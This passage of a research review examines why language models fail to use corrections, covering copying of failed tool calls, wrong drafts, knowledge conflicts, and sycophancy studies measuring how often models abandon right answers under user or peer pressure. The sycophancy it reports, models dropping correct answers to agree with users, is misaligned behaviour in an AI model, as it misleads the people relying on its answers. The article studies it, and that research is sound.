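| SmolLM2-1.7B, tool calls | 11.67 | 2.24 | 13.91 |
| SmolLM2-360M, program repair | 71.02 | −0.67 | 70.35 |

For tool calls, the text accounted for 83% of the increase on average, and the error message made repetition slightly more likely still, perhaps because it mentions the tool and the argument again. In program repair, where the failed attempt is a whole Python function, the error message did discourage repetition, but far too weakly to matter. (The totals there are larger mainly because the programs are longer.)

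Adding the correct way to use the tool and a hint about the mistake to the error message did not clearly change how likely the model was to repeat the failed call. Neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Repetition became more likely when the error message quoted the call, and also after a second failure of the same call.

When the models always chose the most probable token, they produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. This is the paper's best-known figure, but nearly all of it came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated 27% to 43% of the calls. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated 3%, and the other two models repeated none. A less strict measure compares the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct one. The failed call's share of the probability rose in every model, from 6% to 54% on average.

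Larger models in the same family copied less. A line through the six results predicts zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out just one model can move that estimate to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan includes the estimate mainly to warn readers not to rely on it.

### Copying in larger models

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about larger models in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models problems with zero, one or two wrong draft solutions, and told them to check any drafts before solving the problem. The drafts were real mistakes by some of the open models in the study, and those models solved the chosen problems only some of the time. The table shows averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

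| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | −13.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | −33.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | −15.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | −14.5 points |

The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost very little. Size made a large difference in the GPT-OSS family but a negligible one in Qwen3, so the two models' better results may have more to do with training than with size. They also had the fewest errors to begin with, and they were reading weaker models' mistakes, which may be easier to reject than their own.

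Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy on most of the tests was still substantially lower than when the models had not seen the draft.

Seeing a wrong draft also affected the structure of the models' later solutions. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, and the distance between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. When the models discovered the error themselves, Nvidia's Nemotron models did about as well as without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

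More wrong drafts made the drop larger, which suggests that some of the resistance in *Feedback Friction* came from failed attempts accumulating in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues did not try removing these attempts, so their results cannot show how much of the resistance came from them.

### Removing the failed attempt

If copying is the problem, one remedy is to remove the failed attempt from the prompt. Gumaan tested several ways of doing this on 24 office tasks, such as writing a file or looking up a contact, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions.

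| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed in the prompt | 42% | 31% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A short description of the error replaced the call | 33% | 16% |
| The program deleted all trace of the failure | 33% | 80% |
| Call stayed, but the program blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
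| Description replaced the call and the program blocked repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting everything led to the most repetition. It restored the prompt that had produced the mistake, and because the model always chose the most probable token, it often made the same mistake again. Random sampling would probably reduce this repetition. The prompt has to change after a failure, and the new prompt should include information about the error but not the failed text.

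Reducing repetition did not help the model solve more tasks. In one task, the model sent the same faulty call five times while trying to save a number to a file. When the program blocked that call, the model sent it again with pieces of the error message attached as an extra argument. In about 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary sentences when it needed to make a tool call, and no change to the record of failures would fix that.

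The instruction not to repeat calls did not clearly reduce repetition, but the model solved 14 tasks with it instead of 10. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the improvement, and a test of one small model on 24 tasks is too limited to rely on.

Tests with larger models also partly support removing failed text. Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite or filter the wrong drafts first. They also trained models to start over after judging a draft wrong. Both methods helped, but neither restored accuracy to its level without a draft. Samanta and colleagues had more success by cutting solutions off at the first faulty step. For programs, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of three small models, concludes that failing code alone is not reliable feedback.

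A chatbot user can do something similar by editing the original question to include the correction, or by starting a new conversation. The correction then has to make sense without the model's earlier answer. For example, "include only values greater than the limit" still works, but "you put < instead of >" is useless because the code it refers to is gone.

### Conflict with knowledge stored in the weights

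A correction can also contradict something the model learned in training. Researchers usually study this by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and asking for the capital. The answer shows whether the model relied on the prompt or on its memory. These results are easy to interpret, but they are only indirectly relevant to correct corrections, because a model in these experiments is right to ignore the false statement.

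Several studies find that larger models rely more on memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports this for a set of 31 models, although families and types of post-training differed widely. Part of the trend arises because some of the smaller models had never learned the relevant facts, such as who wrote a particular book, so they had no remembered answer that could conflict with the prompt.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in models that read images as well as text. For example, a test might pair a picture of the Empire State Building with text calling it the Eiffel Tower. Among Qwen2.5-VL models, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones generally kept their original answer more often.

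Other results do not fit this pattern. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave models arguments about 107 disputed questions, such as whether to take down historic statues. Llama 3.1 scored 5.4 with 8 billion parameters and 5.2 with 405 billion on a 0–100 scale of how far arguments changed a model's position. An argument that contradicted all the others in the prompt moved the smaller model less than the larger one in each of the three families they compared. They also cite *ConflictBank* (2024), which found larger models more susceptible to conflicting information than smaller ones in the same family.

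These studies measure different things. On a disputed question, a model has no stored fact that contradicts the argument, and a larger model may follow the argument better. On questions of fact, how well a model knows the particular fact may matter more than its size.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) provides evidence that models are less likely to follow a prompt that contradicts what they know when they are more certain of that knowledge. This applies when a model is already drawing on its stored knowledge, for example because it has just given its answer, which is also the situation in most corrections. A Llama model followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% for those it was most certain of, and all five models in the study showed the same tendency.

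That seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found no link between a topic's popularity and the response to feedback. The difference may arise because *Feedback Friction* masked the answers, so a model told that its first answer was wrong had to recall the right one itself. A popular topic might make the first answer harder to correct but the right one easier to recall, and these effects could cancel out.

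According to *Task Matters* (2025), a conflict with stored knowledge has little effect when a task needs hardly any knowledge, but does substantial harm when the task depends on it. Such a conflict could therefore plausibly explain why a model rejects a corrected date or name, but is much less likely to explain a mistake in algebra.

The practical remedy is to give evidence along with the correction. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) strengthened the evidence for a statement in four stages, and the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the statement rose from 49.4% to 73.5%. The model also followed the prompt more often on hard questions than on easy ones, which again suggests that well-known facts are the most difficult to override.

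Lou and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations directly. They separately averaged the activations for questions asked with and without a conflicting passage, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction from relying on memory to relying on the prompt. Shifting the activations in this direction made four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters follow the prompt 6 to 19 percentage points more often on one test. The same direction helped models use retrieved documents, earlier conversations and explicit rules.

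Neither remedy has been shown to help a model use a correct correction after a wrong answer. Both were tested on conflicts in which the prompt was false, so they also make a model more likely to accept false statements. Activation changes also require access to the model's weights.

The order of information in the prompt may also matter. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that contradict each other rather than the model's memory, and found that models gave more weight to the text that came first. In summaries of documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on what Llama 3.1 8B wrote. A wrong answer normally comes before its correction, so it may have the same advantage, although the study did not test this.

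### When the model cannot carry out the repair

A model may also follow a correction as far as it can and still get the answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that models responded that they understood the feedback and were willing to change their answer more than 95% of the time, including when they then failed to apply it. These responses are weak evidence that the models understood the correction but could not apply it, because models trained to be agreeable tend to say they understand whether or not they do.

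Multiplication in base 16 is a better example. The feedback for these problems could include all the intermediate products, and the program masked only the final sum. A model that followed the feedback would have had little to do except add numbers in base 16, yet the models left at least four in five problems unsolved. Some of the feedback was wrong, because GPT-4.1 mini also had trouble with base 16, but the target accuracy accounted for this and the models still fell short of it.

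*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a related case. When a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, it reached the right one for only about 6% of the questions it had failed. It also gave up many right answers when told they were wrong, which suggests that it changed its answers easily but lacked the knowledge to correct them.

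Models sometimes fail to correct an answer even when they are able to. When Jiang and colleagues discarded answers already marked wrong, scores went up, so the models could sometimes produce the right answer but kept giving another. More detailed feedback also raised scores a great deal, which would not have happened if the models had been unable to correct their answers.

If a model can't make the repair, rewording the correction is unlikely to help, and the model needs a correction that leaves it less to do. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed that accuracy rises as the prompt reveals more of the solution, and Hossain and colleagues had some success giving a separate hint for each step. A calculator would be the natural solution for arithmetic, but Jiang and colleagues did not give their models one. Further training can also help, as Klissarov and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

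Adding the correction to the original question and starting again without the failed attempt often reveals why a model didn't use the correction. If the model now succeeds in most of several tries, its old answer was probably interfering. If it still gives the old answer, and that answer is a well-known fact or name, adding evidence for the correction may change its response. If it gives different wrong answers, the correction probably needs to include more of the solution.

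## When the correction itself is wrong

Users misremember dates, and a teacher model may work from a faulty answer key, but the remedies for an ignored correction assume that the correction is right. A model that accepts every correction also accepts the wrong ones, much as some Llama-2 models gave more biased answers when researchers told them to. Being easy to correct is useful only if the model can also, at least sometimes, recognize a wrong correction.

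Two rates describe how well it does this:

- The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a model puts right after a right correction.
- The abandonment rate is the share of right answers that a model gives up after a wrong correction.

The attempt-and-correct experiment measures only the repair rate.

### The break-even share of wrong corrections

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Users then correct 200 of the answers. The receptive model has a repair rate of 95% and an abandonment rate of 80%. The resistant model's rates are 60% and 10%. The table shows how many right answers each model ends up with.

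| Wrong corrections | Receptive model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 800 + 152 − 32 = 920 | 800 + 96 − 4 = 892 |
| 100 of 200 | 800 + 95 − 80 = 815 | 800 + 60 − 10 = 850 |

The receptive model does better if a fifth of the corrections are wrong and worse if half are. Even when half are wrong, it still repairs far more errors.

Let w be the share of corrections that are wrong, r the repair rate and k the abandonment rate. Each correction then adds (1 − w)r − wk right answers on average. The two models gain equally when

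(1 − w)(0.95 − 0.60) = w(0.80 − 0.10), and therefore w = 1/3

The receptive model is the better choice only if fewer than a third of the corrections are wrong. For a single model, corrections do more harm than good once w exceeds r/(r + k), which is 54% for the receptive model and 86% for the resistant one. (A user may also replace one wrong answer with another, but that leaves accuracy unchanged.)

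*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) derives the same formula for a user who questions every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The share of challenges that are wrong then equals the model's accuracy, so questioning everything becomes riskier as models improve. The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* is an extreme case. After its last stage of training, its repair rate was 6.4% and its abandonment rate was 32.3%, so its break-even accuracy was about 17%. Its actual accuracy was 41%, and telling it that every answer was wrong lowered that by about nine points.

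### Both rates in ten models

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared both rates in ten models on 600 four-option multiple-choice questions. The user suggested the right option when a model's answer was wrong, and a wrong option when the answer was right. The last column gives r/(r + k) for six of the models.

| Model | Repair rate | Abandonment rate | Break-even share of wrong corrections |
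|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5% | 24.9% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 68% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | 42% |

SmolLM3-3B had a perfect repair rate because it accepted every suggestion. It would have ranked first in an experiment that corrected only wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B abandoned right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o resemble the hypothetical pair, and Haiku does better only if fewer than about 34% of the corrections are wrong.

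The three smallest models in the table had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have made them look worse than they are. The kind of wrong correction matters too. GPT-4o mini almost never accepted a wrong option that the user named, but it often changed its answer after vaguer objections. In only about 38% of cases did it keep its right answer through all three of a wrong suggestion, an expression of doubt and an appeal to authority.

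### One user's opinion in 21 wordings

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models, the smallest with one billion parameters, on 42,608 factual questions, mostly trivia and school science. Each model answered every question once without a user's opinion in the prompt and again with a right or wrong one, such as "I think the answer is X." It had to reply with only a word or phrase, without reasoning. The opinion came before the answer, so it resembles a hint more than a correction of an earlier answer.

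The table gives averages over the models and nine topics.

| Answer without an opinion | User's opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 19.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 52.8% became right |
| Right | Right | 4.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.6% became right |

The last two rows show that some answers change whenever the prompt does. Even so, right opinions affected wrong answers much more than wrong opinions affected right ones. The models were also more easily misled on questions they were less likely to answer correctly. They changed about 44% of their right answers on the hardest questions, compared with 12% on the easiest.

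Seo and colleagues tested 21 wordings to find out what makes a user's opinion persuasive to a model. Claiming to be an expert in the subject or putting pressure on the model made little difference. Saying "I am not very sure" made the opinion less persuasive. The most effective wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was wrong, this wording reduced accuracy by 29 points, to 28%, while the next most effective, which attributed the opinion to an expert, reduced it by 16. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" wording may change the task. The user has already said what "we" think, so a model that repeats it may be answering the question as asked.

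Larger models were better at keeping their right answers when the user was wrong. Most of this improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, after which it levelled off. Seo and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no better at recovering from their own errors, by which they mean reaching the right answer after the user has suggested a wrong one. When the user suggested the right answer, larger models in most families accepted it more often, although Mistral's did not. The two abilities that matter for corrections, resisting wrong ones and accepting right ones, therefore both tended to improve with size.

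### Four assistants that agree on a wrong answer

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, replaced the user with a group of four scripted AI assistants. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again, adding that all four assistants had given the same wrong answer. They tested 23 open models from 19 families, each with between 14 and 70 billion parameters.

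On average, the models switched to the group's answer on 22.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 54.8% of the harder questions from GPQA. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering options, they switched on 71.0% of questions. A single wrong assistant changed 11.2% of the MMLU answers. Making the four assistants say they were certain reduced their influence slightly, while adding a vague one-line reason increased it slightly.

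More accurate models tended to yield less to wrong corrections. On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and yielding was r = −0.64, where −1 is a perfect downward line and 0 is no linear relation. Yielding had almost no correlation with active parameters, the number a model uses for each token (r = +0.01). For example, Yi-1.5-34B yielded on 1.8% of the questions and Seed-OSS-36B on 58.5%, although the two are nearly the same size.

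Lucky guesses could explain part of the correlation between accuracy and yielding, since weaker models guess more often and may abandon a guess more easily. To test this, Hussain and Nielbo repeated the analysis using only answers that a model had kept when one assistant disagreed. The average rate of yielding fell to 14.7%, but its correlation with accuracy was still −0.62. The correlation was weaker on GPQA and close to absent on SimpleQA, where nearly all the models had very low accuracy.

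### Why the two studies seem to disagree about size

Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, while Hussain and Nielbo found that size made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different models. Six of the 14 models in the first study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of the improvement occurred in that range. Hussain and Nielbo's smallest model had 14 billion, so they tested only models above the size at which the trend had levelled off.

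Seo and colleagues also tested several sizes from each developer, while the other study included only one model from most families. Differences in training between the 19 families could easily hide a modest effect of size. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared models within families and found that larger ones gave in to users less, with reductions of up to 81.4%.

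Hussain and Nielbo measure model size by active parameters, but their appendix also lists every model's total size and rate of yielding. The correlation between total size and yielding on MMLU is also about 0.01, so their use of active parameters does not explain the difference.

The tasks differed too. Seo and colleagues used one user's opinion, which is weaker pressure than Hussain and Nielbo's four assistants in agreement. Seo and colleagues also asked mostly questions without answer options and counted any change from right to wrong, whereas Hussain and Nielbo counted only switches to the group's answer. These differences make the percentages hard to compare, but they don't obviously explain why size would matter in one study and not the other.

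Both results would make sense if models resist wrong corrections better on questions they can already answer correctly. Among very small models, larger ones can usually answer more questions correctly. Above 14 billion parameters, training may matter more than size, which would explain why accuracy still predicts resistance but size does not. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Whether resistance costs receptivity

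Hussain and Nielbo also asked whether prompts that make a model keep its answer under pressure make it less likely to correct its errors when the group is right. They define resistance as the share of right answers a model keeps when the group is wrong, and receptivity as its repair rate when the group is right. They argue that existing remedies improve one only by reducing the other. The table shows their results for MMLU.

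| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| One of the four assistants gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Change the answer only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
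| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% |

Without the last row, the points lie close to a downward line (R² = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On average, receptivity falls by about two points for each point that resistance rises. This seems plausible because the assistants mostly just state an answer. A right group looks the same as a wrong one, so an instruction to trust the assistants less has to apply to both.

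The evidence for a trade-off between resistance and receptivity is strong. The line relating them slopes downward within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two tests, so the trade-off is not an artifact of averaging across models. The evidence that all the remedies lie on one line is weaker. Compared with the expert role or the demand for a specific reason, telling the model to focus on the question led to slightly higher resistance and about four to five points more receptivity. The remedies therefore sacrifice different amounts of receptivity, and some are better than others on both measures.

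Asking the model to reconsider the question raises resistance by 7.9 points but lowers receptivity by 15.3, so it helps overall only if more than about 66% of corrections are wrong. The threshold for the instruction to focus on the question is about 53%. Few users are wrong that often when they correct a model, so both instructions would probably do more harm than good in ordinary use.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected many correct ones. Prompts warning against deference to the user also made models less willing to follow reliable sources.

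Shapira and colleagues then looked for a common cause inside two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found and zeroed 1,000 weights that made the models agree with mistaken users. The models then agreed with mistaken users less often, but they also accepted fewer right corrections from experts and reference works. Their general abilities barely changed. This suggests that accepting right and wrong corrections depends partly on the same weights, which would make it hard to change one without the other.

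None of this shows that the trade-off is unavoidable. Hussain and Nielbo tested only prompt changes, with one wording each, and their last row is an exception.

### Giving the model a way to check

Reasoning before answering was the only change that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, although neither gain was statistically clear. Hussain and Nielbo then separated the 20 subjects in which a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that depend mainly on memory. Reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in the first group but made almost no difference in the second. They divided the subjects this way after noticing the pattern, so it needs a new test, but it makes sense that a model can judge a correction better if it can work out the answer itself.

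Lee's results with small models support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B had at most 96 tokens to respond to "Are you sure?", it corrected 21.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.0% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.1% and abandoned 12.6%. Questioning every answer lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points under the shorter limit and raised it by 3.8 points under the longer one. On the same questions, Qwen3-4B both corrected more wrong answers and abandoned more right ones when it could reply at greater length, but the increase in corrections was far larger.

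Both experiments probably overstate how much corrections help. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so they would have fixed some of their errors by reasoning on a second try, even without a correction.

Putting evidence in the correction is less dependable, because wrong corrections can come with evidence too. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) had a model write persuasive messages for right and wrong answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini accepted about 8 percentage points more of the right corrections and 9 points more of the wrong ones when the messages cited data than when they simply repeated the answer. For seven smaller open models, citing data did not raise acceptance of either kind. Evidence helps a model accept more right corrections and fewer wrong ones only if the model can check it, or if people who are wrong usually have less of it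 to offer.

### Training on right and wrong corrections

A model trained only to resist soon stops listening. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared this kind of training with a balanced version:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question, and a program generates several possible replies at each turn.
2. The program scores each reply by how many right answers it contains or leads to later in the discussion.
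3. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. The balanced version uses equal numbers of cases in which the model should stand firm and cases in which it should change its answer.

They tested the trained models on new discussions, half of them with a wrong correction and half with a right one.

| Model and training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 27.1% | 59.2% |
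| Trained only to resist | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Balanced training | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced training | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both resistance and repair rates for the 70B model. For the 8B model, it more than doubled resistance and left the repair rate about the same. Mistral 7B kept many more of its right answers, but its repair rate fell by 6 points. The probabilities that the trained 8B model gave to its own answer and the proposed one were enough for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues to predict whether it would switch. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. This works only if the model has learned something about the right answer, so it would probably help less with obscure facts.

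Later attempts had mixed results. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on both right and wrong corrections. On safety questions, its abandonment rate fell from 94% to 14%, while its repair rate hardly changed. On general knowledge questions, its abandonment rate fell only from 97% to 74%, and its repair rate dropped from 99% to 89%. For general knowledge, the training is still a net benefit if more than about 29% of corrections are wrong.

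*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a training method that rewards careful reasoning. The three models trained this way resisted wrong suggestions but still accepted 65% to 80% of correct ones, compared with 27% to 47% after ordinary training against sycophancy.

The broadest test is less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on four question sets to resist pressure that came without evidence and to accept reference notes that supported the right answer. Training on both goals together avoided a trade-off in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It worked worst for Qwen3-8B, which had abandoned only 17% of its right answers before training and became easier to mislead on three of the four question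 sets.
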